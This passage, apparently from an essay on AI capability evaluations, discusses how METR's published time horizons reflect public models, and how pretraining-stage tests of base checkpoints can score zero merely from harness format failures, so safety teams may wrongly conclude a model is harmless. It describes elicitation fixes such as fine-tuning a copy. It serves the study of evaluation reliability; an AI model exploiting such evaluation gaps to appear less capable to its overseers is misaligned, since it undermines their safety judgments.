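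Under this procedure, someone would probably have noticed that davinci-002 wrote its commands in the wrong format and might have changed the harness to accept them. But all the adjustments METR describes leave the weights unchanged, and its account of the process doesn't mention fine-tuning a model for the evaluation or testing base checkpoints. The published horizons are for public models, so they describe the agents people can use rather than the most capable ones that further training could produce from the same weights.

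The tests during pretraining that Kinniment and colleagues wanted would have to deal with both problems. A developer has only base checkpoints at that stage. If one scored zero, like the models in Yu and colleagues' cold-start test, a safety team could conclude that it was harmless when it had only failed to use the harness. The team could reduce this risk by running the checkpoint in a format that suits base models, or by briefly fine-tuning a copy on agent runs before testing it. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it reveals some of the ability that the original checkpoint can't show under any prompt.
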